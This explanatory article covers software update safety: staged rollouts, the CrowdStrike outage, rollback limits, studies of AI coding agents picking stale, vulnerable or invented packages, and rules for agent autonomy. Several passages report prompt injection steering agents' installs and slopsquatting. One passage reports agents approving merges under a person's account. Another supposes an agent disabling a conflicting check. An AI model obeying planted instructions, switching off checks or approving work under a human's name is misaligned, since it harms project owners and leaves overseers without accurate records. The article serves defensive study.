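The team has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure before the next stage. On average, two machines fail in the first group, whereas about 200 would fail if the update were released without stages.

But the team also has to recognize that the update caused the failure. Suppose one machine in 200 fails during the same period for unrelated reasons. A strict stop rule will then halt many good updates, and a lenient one will miss more bad ones:

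| First group | Stop rule | Bad update halted | Good update halted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | 1 failure | 92% | 39% |
| 100 machines | 2 failures | 71% | 9% |
| 500 machines | 6 failures | 99% | 4% |

With 100 machines, the team has to accept either frequent false alarms or a good chance of missing the fault. With 500, it mostly avoids both problems, although a bad update then breaks about ten machines. Adding a stage of this size between the first 1% and the full release has little downside.

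A first group without failures is limited evidence that an update is safe. If the update works on all 100 machines in the group, a fault could still affect as many as 3% of machines, because a fault that common would cause no failures in a group of 100 about one time in 20. A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a group that size.

The calculation also assumes that the first group resembles the rest. If the fault affects only one old model of server and the first group contains none of those servers, the team won't see the fault, however long it waits. Choosing the first group at random is safer than using the IT department's own laptops. A slow memory leak might take days to appear, so a team that waited only an hour would miss it no matter how many machines it had updated.

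Small teams can stage a release by dividing traffic instead of machines. Even if the Express service runs on only four servers, the team can send 1% of requests to the new version. If the fault affects one request in 50, about 20 of the first 1,000 requests to that version will fail.

Staging does little against malware. A malicious release can copy credentials from the first machine it reaches without slowing the service or causing an error, so every health measure looks normal. Staging also delays urgent fixes. For a flaw like the one in PHP, a team could shorten each stage to several minutes and still catch an update that crashes servers at startup.

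### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages. The update was for Falcon, software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the update, released at 04:09 UTC, was a configuration file for gathering data on possible new attack techniques. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

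CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that more than eight million devices had crashed by then. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such files, but a bug in the checker let this one through. According to the trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels, the company released the file because it trusted the checker, its March tests of that type of file and the success of earlier files.

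Even a first group of ten machines would have been enough to reveal the problem. If only half of the machines that loaded the file had crashed, there would have been a 99.9% chance of at least one crash in the group within minutes. An hour's delay would have done customers little harm because the file only collected data, though some security updates are urgent.

Customers could hold back new versions of the Falcon program, but not these configuration files. Other products have similar gaps, and a policy that covers only version numbers won't close them. A team should list everything that can change how its machines behave, including data files and remote settings.

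Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later. *CrowdStrike failure* reports that the company promised to test such files locally and release them in stages. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

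### What a rollback can and can't undo

A rollback returns a system to the version it ran before. Rolling back a web service is easier than rolling back millions of laptops, because the team controls the servers and can keep the previous build with its exact packages. Rebuilding from the old manifest is less reliable, because it may bring in different package versions.

More frequent updates require more capacity to undo them. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes the increase in merged changes that led Spotify to review its controls. If the share of bad changes stays the same, twice as many changes will cause twice as many failures. Singer writes that Spotify is expanding its rollback capacity and scheduling automated changes for when the team that owns each service is at work and can respond.

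#### Changed data

Suppose a new version of a database library stores dates in a different format. The service runs it for six hours and takes 2,000 orders before the team finds a fault. The old version can't read those orders. Restoring yesterday's backup would give the team a working database but lose those orders.

The usual solution is to split the update in two. The team first deploys a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once that version runs everywhere, the team deploys a second version that writes the new format. If the second version fails, the team can return to the first without losing data. An agent that updates the library in one step removes this option, and the tests will catch the problem only if one of them makes the old version read data written by the new one.

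#### Reopened holes

Rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability, possibly while attackers are searching for it. A team that rolls back a whole build also loses every other fix in that build, which is a good reason to release urgent fixes separately. It is often safer to keep the fix and turn off the broken feature, or to take the service offline until someone repairs it.

Automatic rollback could remove a security fix during an attack. If the fix works by rejecting malicious requests, an attack will increase the number of rejections, and a program that counts these as errors could treat the update as faulty. For security fixes, the stop rule should count failures of legitimate requests, and a person should approve any return to a vulnerable version.

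#### Stolen credentials

Going back to the previous version is only the first step in dealing with a malicious release. If the package has already run, the attacker may have copied passwords, access tokens and signing keys, which keep working even after a coding agent assigned through GitHub has removed the package and passed every test. The malware may also have installed something else, as it did in the axios attack.

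The team has to revoke every credential that the affected machines could reach, issue new ones, and check whether anyone has used the old ones. It should do this from a clean machine, since malware that is still running could steal the replacements. It should also rebuild the affected machines instead of just removing the package. The team can't undo the copying of customer data by an attacker, and it may have a legal duty to report it.

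## How well AI agents choose packages and versions

Tests and staged releases catch some bad updates, but a team needs them less often if its agent chooses well. An agent can pick a version with a known vulnerability, choose one that is years out of date, or name a package that doesn't exist. Agents make most of these mistakes when they rely on memory, and a simple lookup prevents many of them. But an agent that always takes the newest release it finds loses the protection of a cooldown.

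### Vulnerable versions in agents' pull requests

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues at Purdue University published the largest comparison of agents with people, an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes. They compared the agents' 53,277 changes mentioned earlier with those in 6,618 pull requests by people. They looked up each added or updated version in a vulnerability database, counting only vulnerabilities that were public before the author opened the pull request.

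| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Balance | 98 more introduced than fixed | 1,316 more fixed than introduced |

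Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did. Their vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. More than a third needed a major upgrade, probably because the agents had picked much older versions. But a smaller share of the vulnerabilities that agents introduced were critical, at 12% compared with 23% for people.

The balance of vulnerabilities fixed and introduced makes agents look worse than it should. If they had picked vulnerable versions at the same rate as people, they would have done so about 617 times instead of 924. They would then have fixed about 209 more vulnerabilities than they introduced, still far short of the 1,316 for people. Most of the gap therefore comes from agents fixing fewer existing vulnerabilities, which depends on the tasks they are given, since an agent asked to add a button to a web page has no reason to update the encryption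 library.

Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether agents and people worked on similar tasks, but their counts suggest that the tasks differed. The human pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes each, while the agents' contained fewer than two. Both groups come from AIDev, a collection of agents' work on GitHub described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). An earlier account of the collection, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), defines the human group as pull requests that no autonomous coding agent created, drawn from the same popular projects. If that definition included Dependabot's pull requests, a bot made some of the fixes counted as human.

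The agents are also old. They opened these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of them and Claude Code just over 1%. A single pull request that sets up a project from an outdated template can add dozens of vulnerable versions, so the gap between 2.46% and 1.64% is less certain than the large totals suggest. The study is decent evidence that the agents of early 2025 chose somewhat worse than people, but it provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

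Twist and Zhang found that the dependencies agents added in the same collection were mostly testing and development tools, such as pytest. For these, as for build tools, a malicious release is usually a bigger danger than an unpatched vulnerability. Reviewers merged 57% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all pull requests in the study.

*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) searched 4,022 of the collection's agent pull requests for "security smells", patterns that often signal a weakness. It found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests, and 82.3% of the smells concerned supply chain integrity. A smell is only a warning sign, and a language model helped label them, so this doesn't mean that 38.9% of the changes were dangerous.

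#### A proposed benchmark

Most tests of coding agents score only whether the finished program works. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would also score the agent's dependency choices. Each task gives the agent a fixed copy of a project and a reference date, and the scoring uses only advisories published by that date.

In some tasks, the project already contains a suitable library, and the agent should use it. Others require a new library, or make one look useful when it isn't needed. The rest require a version change that avoids vulnerable and forbidden releases. In one task, the agent has to fix failing date-parsing tests. It passes if it uses the project's existing date parser, and fails if it adds another or writes its own.

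The agent would do each task twice, once with a written dependency policy and once without. An agent that does well only with the policy can follow rules but lacks judgment of its own, so a team would have to write its rules down. The researchers also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has the library. These would expose an agent that scores well by never adding a library.

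The January paper presents a design but no results for any agent. None of the proposed scores measures how old a release is, so an agent that installed a malicious release an hour after publication could get full marks. A task's written policy could close this gap by setting a minimum release age.

### Versions recalled from memory

Models tend to specify old package versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, without lookup tools. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each imported library, each model's median version was 9 to 31 months older than the end of its training data. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent training data, up to January 2026, but also the longest lag, with a median version from June 2023.

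Newer training data won't necessarily solve the problem, because a model will still see older versions more often. A version that has been out for years appears in many more tutorials and projects than one from last month. Different models also choose the same versions. For requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% of the answers across all ten models gave version 2.31.0. A security flaw in such a version could end up in many projects.

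Between 37% and 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known vulnerability. This is much higher than the Purdue figure, partly because it counts tasks instead of versions and because the researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also assumed the newest release as of February 2026 wherever a model gave no version. The most common vulnerable entry, Django 6.0.1, is newer than nearly all the models' training data, so most of its 400 appearances probably come from that assumption. Django 6.0.1 also shows that the newest release can have known vulnerabilities.

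About 11% of the versions the models gave either never existed or were for packages that aren't on PyPI. Wang and colleagues also cite an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations in which 28% of the suggested versions were made up. That figure is a useful lead, but it can't establish a general rate without information on how the analysts chose the cases.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the models a vetted version for each library cut the share to between 11% and 28% and made most models' code much more likely to run. On a separate set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46% with vetted versions and 7% without them, largely because many of the versions it specified from memory would not install.

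#### What current agents do

Coding agents can look versions up, but they don't always do it. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) at KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested two recent combinations of tool and model: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote ten tasks for each of six ecosystems. In each task, they asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies. One task, for example, was to set up a Python project for heavy matrix calculations. Each agent did every task three times.

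The study counts a version as stale if the agent's declaration doesn't lead to the package's newest stable release. It excludes runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, often because the agent wrote the feature itself.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
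| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where they used a package manager. A command such as `npm install react` finds the newest release and writes it into the manifest, so the model doesn't need to remember a version. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote versions from memory every time. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the stale share falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek, so the overall rates depend heavily on how many workflows a team asks its agents to write. The perfect npm scores come from only eight or nine runs each, too few to rule out an occasional mistake.

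An outdated version isn't always vulnerable. In the workflows, the agents typically wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. The maintainers can move the `v4` label to a newer release, so the workflow still receives any fixes they publish for version 4. The movable label may be a bigger problem than the old version, because an attacker who takes over the project can move it too, and every workflow that uses it will then run the attacker's code.

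Looking up a version doesn't guarantee a good choice. Opus checked Maven's central registry in 24 of its 30 Java runs and DeepSeek in 14. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, DeepSeek found that the newest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Some old versions were sensible choices. One task required a project that works with Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language because newer releases don't support Java 7. A rule that treats every old version as a mistake will break projects like this one.

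### Invented package names

A model that recalls package names from memory sometimes produces one that nobody has published. An attacker can then publish malware under that name and wait for people or agents to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting.

The first large study of how often models recommend nonexistent packages, by Spracklen and colleagues in 2025, covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others.

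The apparent improvement on the 2024 commercial models may come from better counting. The first versions of Churilov's paper used a method closer to the original study's and gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The rates fell by about a fifth after Churilov checked every name against the live registries and stopped counting correct import statements as invented names when the module and package names differ. Even so, at a rate of 4%, about one in every 25 package mentions would be an invented name.

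All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale yet. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware.

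Small models that people can run on their own computers do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in four programming languages. Between 16% and 48% of the packages the models named did not exist. The researchers also found that counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages because they aren't on PyPI can overstate the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this error and found no cases, so the correction doesn't apply to every earlier figure.

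Djire and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the problem without retraining the models. Giving the models matching entries from the registry worked best on average, lowering the rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. When the prompt itself asked for a package that didn't exist, most models often complied, and no defense worked for all of them.

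The models in these experiments could not check a registry. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself. But once an attacker registers the invented name, the installation succeeds, and checking that the package exists no longer catches the mistake. As with lookalike packages, a minimum age requirement helps only until the attacker's package is old enough to pass, so a team also needs a list of approved packages or a person to review each new one.

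### Checking versions as the agent writes them

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to correct stale and invented dependencies before they reach the project. It runs as a hook, a program that the agent's tool starts at a fixed point whatever the model decides. When the agent tries to save a manifest or run an installation command with a version in it, YUL looks up every dependency in the registry. It blocks the action in three cases:

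- The agent has written an exact version older than the newest release.
- The agent has written a range that excludes the newest release.
- The package doesn't exist.

YUL then returns a message with the version to use, or asks for a real package if the agent invented the name. When the agent tries again, YUL repeats the check. For example, if the agent writes `numpy==1.26.4` when the newest release is 2.5.4, YUL blocks the write and suggests 2.5.4. It accepts `numpy>=1.26.4` because that range includes the newest release. An earlier version of YUL, which KTH describes on its website, checked only exact versions in three registries.

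With YUL running, Opus first tried to write a stale version in 42 runs, and 39 of those (93%) ended on the newest release. For DeepSeek, 52 of 54 such runs (96%) did. More than half of these runs involved GitHub Actions workflows, where YUL replaced the movable label with the identifier of one exact commit, which an attacker can't redirect. Outside GitHub Actions, YUL corrected 10 of 13 stale runs for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek.

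The study scored the final version number, not whether the program worked with it. A new project can usually start on the newest release, but in an existing project, a forced upgrade to a new major version could break working code, and agents often fail to repair it. Two of the three Opus failures came from a part of the Rust manifest that YUL couldn't read, and the third came from deliberately choosing an older version for compatibility.

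#### Corrections that looked like an attack

DeepSeek failed twice, both times because it didn't believe the correction. In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 of its Maven runs, its reasoning suggested that YUL's message might be a prompt injection. The suggested releases were newer than its training data. It wrote that one database version "doesn't sound real" and, in another run, that version 7 of an action didn't exist. In some runs, it checked the suggestions against GitHub's records and accepted them.

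Opus raised no such suspicion, but the difference may be due more to the tools than to the models. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook messages as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an error, without identifying its source. A careful agent should question an unexplained instruction to install an unfamiliar version.

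*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that text an agent reads while setting up a project can steer what it installs. Security warnings in the prompt helped only partly, while an automatic check before installation closed most of the gap. The same attack could fail against a model in one tool and succeed against it in another, so a team should test the combination of model and tool it uses.

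An automatic check can still work when the agent follows bad instructions. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, the agent complied, but an automatic check called YUL blocked the edit. YUL would not have stopped an existing malicious package if the agent had requested its newest release.

A team that uses a hook like this should label its messages clearly, so the agent doesn't waste time doubting them. It should also restrict who can change the hook, because an agent that trusts those messages will install whatever version they name.

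### The conflict between newest and aged releases

A rule that always requires the newest release can replace a safe version with a malicious one. For just under three hours on March 31, 2026, the newest release of axios was the malicious version 1.14.1. If an agent had specified the harmless 1.14.0 during that time, YUL's rule would have blocked it and recommended 1.14.1.

Written instructions can cause the same problem. Sharma and colleagues quote a guide in which the Open Source Security Foundation advises telling coding agents to "prefer the latest stable release". They consider this too weak because an agent can ignore it, but an agent that obeys it skips the cooldown. The researchers mention cooldowns only as something that keeps projects on stale versions longer. Cooldowns do have that drawback, but for routine releases a short wait is usually worth it.

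The two checks can also conflict. Suppose a package manager rejects releases younger than three days and YUL rejects any exact version except the newest. If the newest release is one day old, no exact version passes both checks, and the agent may look for a way to switch one off. A range that includes the newest release and an older one would satisfy YUL, but teams often want exact versions, especially in workflows.

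#### A rule that serves both aims

A better rule asks for the newest release that is old enough, and makes an exception for verified fixes. A program can apply it in four steps:

1. List the stable releases that work with the project's language version and other stated requirements.
2. Remove any release that is younger than the minimum age or that the registry has withdrawn.
3. Choose the newest remaining release without a known vulnerability.
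4. If every remaining release has a known vulnerability and a younger release fixes it, choose the fix at once, provided that someone other than the package's publisher has confirmed the advisory and the release passes the checks on where it came from. Waive the minimum age for that package only.

Suppose the minimum age is three days and a package has three compatible releases. Version 4.2.0 is 40 days old, 4.2.1 is nine days old and 4.2.2 is one day old.

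| Situation | Always the newest | Newest that is old enough, except for verified fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No known problems | 4.2.2 | 4.2.1 |
| A confirmed advisory says that 4.2.2 closes a hole in all earlier versions | 4.2.2 | 4.2.2, after checking its origin |
| Only the package's publisher calls 4.2.2 an urgent fix | 4.2.2 | 4.2.1 until someone else confirms it |
| 4.2.2 is malicious, but nobody has noticed yet | 4.2.2 | 4.2.1 |
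| 4.2.1 has a known hole that 4.2.0 doesn't have, and no fix exists | 4.2.2 | 4.2.0 |

In the last case, if the project already runs 4.2.1, choosing 4.2.0 would be a rollback. The program should then report the problem instead of downgrading on its own.

When there are no known vulnerabilities, the rule selects the release that was newest three days ago, so it gives up very little freshness. The models that Wang and colleagues tested produced version numbers from memory that were at least nine months older than the end of their training data. A lookup with a three-day minimum age would therefore correct almost all of the staleness that YUL corrects.

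YUL would need only modest changes to apply this rule. It already looks up the newest release in the registry, and it could also check each version's publication date and whether an advisory covers it. For GitHub Actions, it would have to use the release date instead of the commit date. The package manager and the hook should read the minimum age from the same setting so that their requirements never conflict.

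The check also needs a way to accept deliberately old versions, such as an old Kotlin release for a Java 7 project. The agent can record which requirement rules out the newer releases, and a program can often test that claim against the package's published requirements. If the claim holds but the old version has a known vulnerability, choosing a different version won't solve the problem, and someone has to decide whether to keep supporting Java 7.

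## Which update decisions an agent can make alone

Most update decisions are narrow, and an agent can make many of them without asking anyone. Whether to keep supporting Java 7 is a broader decision, because it depends on customers and money, which an agent can't look up in a package registry.

### Five tests for handing over a decision

1. Can a program check that the decision is right? It can confirm that a release is nine days old, that its hash matches and that the tests still pass. It can't confirm that the service needs a date library.
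2. Can the team undo it? Returning to the previous build usually takes minutes if the update changed no data, but nobody can take back a stolen password.
3. How much can it reach? A code formatter on a machine without credentials can do little harm. A package on the payment server can do a lot, and a new registry setting affects every later installation.
4. Can an attacker influence what the agent reads? Anyone who hijacks a package can write its release notes. Forging signed metadata is much harder.
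5. Does delay cost more than error? It does for a hole that attackers are already using, but hardly ever for a new library.

An agent can decide alone if a program can check the result, the team can undo the update, and the update's reach is small. If delay would be very harmful, the agent may also act when a mistake would be hard to undo. But it should never act on a claim of urgency that comes only from the package's publisher.

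The table applies the tests to eight decisions. Here, "institution" means a body with authority over more than one project, such as a company's security team or a regulator.

| Decision | Who decides | Why | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patch past its cooldown | The agent | Programs can check its age, origin and tests, and rollback is easy | A person approves if the tests barely use the package or the update changes stored data |
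| Verified fix for an exploited hole in an exposed service | The agent, at once, alerting a person | Delay costs far more than error | A person approves if the fix fails an origin check or needs large code changes |
| Major version | A person, after the agent prepares it | The tests often have to change too, so passing them proves less | The agent decides if the original tests pass unedited and the service uses nothing that changed |
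| New direct dependency | A person | It brings in a whole tree and new maintainers, and waiting costs little | The agent decides if the company has already approved the package |
| Release with a new publisher or install script | A person | An honest change and a hijacking can look the same | The agent decides if a trusted record already lists the new publisher or permits the script |
| Change to cooldowns, exceptions, registries or trusted keys | An institution | It affects every later update | The agent may block a single release that someone reports as malicious |
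| Update to a safety-critical or regulated system | An institution | A mistake can injure people, and the law may require approval | The agent decides within a change plan that the institution has approved |
| Update to the agent's own tools | A person, or an institution for a whole company | A compromised agent can't check itself | A separate program may install routine updates under an approved rule |

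For the exploited hole, the agent should install the fix first and immediately alert someone to look for signs of a break-in.

Major version updates need a person because they often take more work than changing the version number, and someone has to decide whether the new behavior suits the project. While collecting tasks for their benchmark, Luo and colleagues found 4,660 merged pull requests in which a bot had proposed the update and people had also changed the project's code or tests. In one, Dependabot updated the glob package from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3.

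A new publisher also calls for a person, who can contact the maintainers outside the project's own pages, which a hijacker may control.

### What a human approver adds

The first argument for wide autonomy is that people patch late. In the sample of 171 pull requests and issues that Hasan and colleagues read, projects adopted the fixed release about 9 days after it came out if a bot had opened the request, and about 89 days after if a developer had. As in the earlier comparison of Dependabot users, the bot may not account for the whole difference. Hasan and colleagues also found no linked pull request or issue for 42% of all the adoptions they could date, so the public record doesn't show whether a second person looked at those updates.

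People tend to approve pull requests for updates quickly. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 502,752 routine Dependabot pull requests in 1,823 GitHub projects. The projects merged 70% of them, half of those within about four hours. The study included only projects that had merged at least ten of the bot's requests, so the merge rate for all projects was probably lower.

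Developers did not necessarily judge the other 30% unsafe. In a sample of ten unmerged requests that developers had worked on, Dependabot had closed nine because a newer version had come out or someone had updated by hand. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar pattern in code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 51.8% of bots' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. The gap arose mostly because newer updates had replaced the bots' older ones. Merge rates are therefore poor evidence of how carefully anyone reviews pull requests.

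Requesting a review doesn't seem to have much effect on whether a change is merged either. In the projects around Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, maintainers merged 86.8% of pull requests with a requested reviewer and 86.3% of those without, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). The median time to merge was about nine hours longer with a requested reviewer. Similar merge rates don't prove that reviews are useless, because people may request them for harder changes, and a reviewer can improve a change before it is merged.

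#### Whether anyone reads the change

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied. AI agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the rest. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, at least one person had reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so the findings don't show that people are more careless with agents' work. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's. The data are old and miss anyone who read a change without commenting.

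Reading the pull request may not help much with an update, because it usually shows only a new version number and hash, while the code that matters is in the package. Approvers may assume that the package's maintainers have reviewed that code, but Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, found that 52.5% of the updates they studied had been only partly reviewed. One in five contained at least one file that they couldn't trace to the package's source repository. Part of the xz backdoor reached its victims in such a file.

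A person approving an update may have little information to judge it by, as the Trivy attack in March 2026 showed. Varun Sharma of the security company StepSecurity, quoted by ReversingLabs, saw projects merge updates to compromised commits that Renovate and Dependabot had proposed. These projects were following the standard advice to pin an exact commit, so a reviewer would have seen one long string of letters and digits replaced by another.

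#### Whether approvers catch what is dangerous

The most direct test of human approval involves shell commands instead of updates. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave each a coding session in which its coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission to run commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

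Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a stake in them. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't hurt them. But real users behave similarly, approving 97% of such prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. People may have more opinions about plans than about commands, but the difference suggests asking them about a few large choices instead of hundreds of small ones.

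In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a startup where Manji is the technical lead. Two engineers there said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed the automatic checks. Approving the same change again after a trivial update took "close to zero effort" and added little. Two engineers are a tiny sample, but their account fits the other evidence. By installing the new version and trying the service, an approver may find a fault that the tests missed and that looking at the version number alone would almost certainly not reveal.

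At Bashi AI, it was also unclear whether a person or an agent had approved some merges. All 263 recent merges by people and coding agents had the required approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. Records can therefore show full compliance with a policy that requires a person's approval, even when agents are approving each other's work.

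#### Notification fatigue and automatic merging

Too many requests can lead people to ignore them or stop updating. In a study of 1,823 projects that used Dependabot, He and colleagues found that 206 (11.3%) had abandoned the bot. Only 27 gave reasons, and nine of those complained of too many notifications. Projects that kept the bot often reduced how many pull requests it could have open at once. Of the changes to this limit made more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it.

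GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, arguing that it could let malicious packages spread without maintainers' supervision. Many developers wanted it anyway. Some projects used outside tools to do it for about 8% of the bot's pull requests, and three others gave the lack of automatic merging as a reason for leaving. One developer said that thanks to good tests, "99.99% of PRs are merged automatically". GitHub's worry was reasonable, as the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed, but its refusal didn't ensure that a person reviewed every update. A built-in feature with a waiting period and a check of each package's origin would probably have been safer than each project's own script.

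### Where a gate still earns its delay

The evidence so far is a good argument against asking people to approve every update, but outsiders can steer agents through the text they read. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers planted instructions in material that agents would come across during 72 tasks, each run ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, followed the attackers' instructions in 5.83% of attempts with automatic review on, and in 19.03% with full access. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code with the classifier on, but with 72 different tasks, the true success rate for attacks on similar tasks could still be around 4%. The attackers had tuned their instructions on an older Claude model, and all the tested software is from July 2026 or earlier.

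A person who approves an update should see facts that a separate program collected, such as the release's age, publisher and new dependencies. If the person reads only the agent's summary, their approval won't protect against a misled agent, because the summary will be misleading too.

An agent's mistake can also repeat across many projects. Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bad update. If their developers decide independently, about one project accepts it, and more than five almost never do. If the same agent decides for all of them in the same way, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 accept it. The average is one project in both cases, but all 1,000 accepting it at once would be a disaster. Different agents can also make some of the same mistakes, since five different models all invented some of the same package names.

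The same concentration can help defenders. In the Java data, nine of the 832 vulnerabilities accounted for 38.6% of the pairings between a vulnerability and a project that depended on the affected code. A shared agent that handled those nine well would have protected thousands of projects. A company can limit the damage from a bad decision by spreading its agents' merges of a release over more than one day.

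#### Comparing the catch with the delay

A gate is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm from the delay:

*c* × *e* × *H* > *t* × *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the update is malicious, *c* the share of malicious updates that the approver stops, and *H* the harm from installing one. The approver takes *t* days, and each day of delay adds an expected harm of *k*. The time the approver spends also counts against requiring approval.

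In the worked example on cooldowns, a routine release had a 1 in 50,000 chance of being malicious and undetected after three days. If an approver catches 13.6% of such releases, as Anthropic's testers did with commands, approval prevents about 0.27 incidents per 100,000 updates. Each extra day of delay causes about 1. An approver who takes a day therefore causes more incidents than they prevent, while one who takes four hours prevents slightly more than they cause, before counting the time spent on approval.

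The results are very different for other decisions:

- For a known fix in the same example, a day's delay causes about 100 incidents per 100,000 updates. The gate would be worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 136 such fixes were malicious.
- For a new dependency, suppose that 1 in 1,000 packages an agent proposes is malicious. The same approver would prevent 13.6 incidents per 100,000 additions, about fifty times as many as for routine updates, and the delay leaves no hole open.

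Nobody has measured how many malicious updates human approvers catch. The share is probably below 13.6% for well-hidden malicious code and above it for a malicious package with an odd name. Like the cooldown formula, the calculation ignores faulty releases. If a package has poor test coverage and someone will try the new version, approval can be worth a day's delay.

### Approving a rule instead of each update

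People can decide how to handle updates in advance instead of approving each one the day it arrives. A cooldown or an automatic merge rule can cover thousands of future releases, and the people who write it can think it through carefully once, discuss it with colleagues and test it on past attacks.

A team running the Express service might let its agent merge an update if all of these hold:

- It is a patch release, numbered 1.0 or above, of a package already in the lockfile.
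- It is at least three days old and came through the same publisher and workflow as before.
- It adds no package and no install script.
- The original tests pass, and the agent hasn't edited them.

A program can check every condition, and none depends on how the agent interprets the release notes. If the team gets 200 update requests a year and this rule handles 170 of them, people review the other 30, or about one every 12 days. They are much more likely to read 30 requests carefully than all 200.

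A separate rule can cover urgent fixes, using the exemption for confirmed advisories described earlier and deadlines from CISA's *BOD 26-04*.

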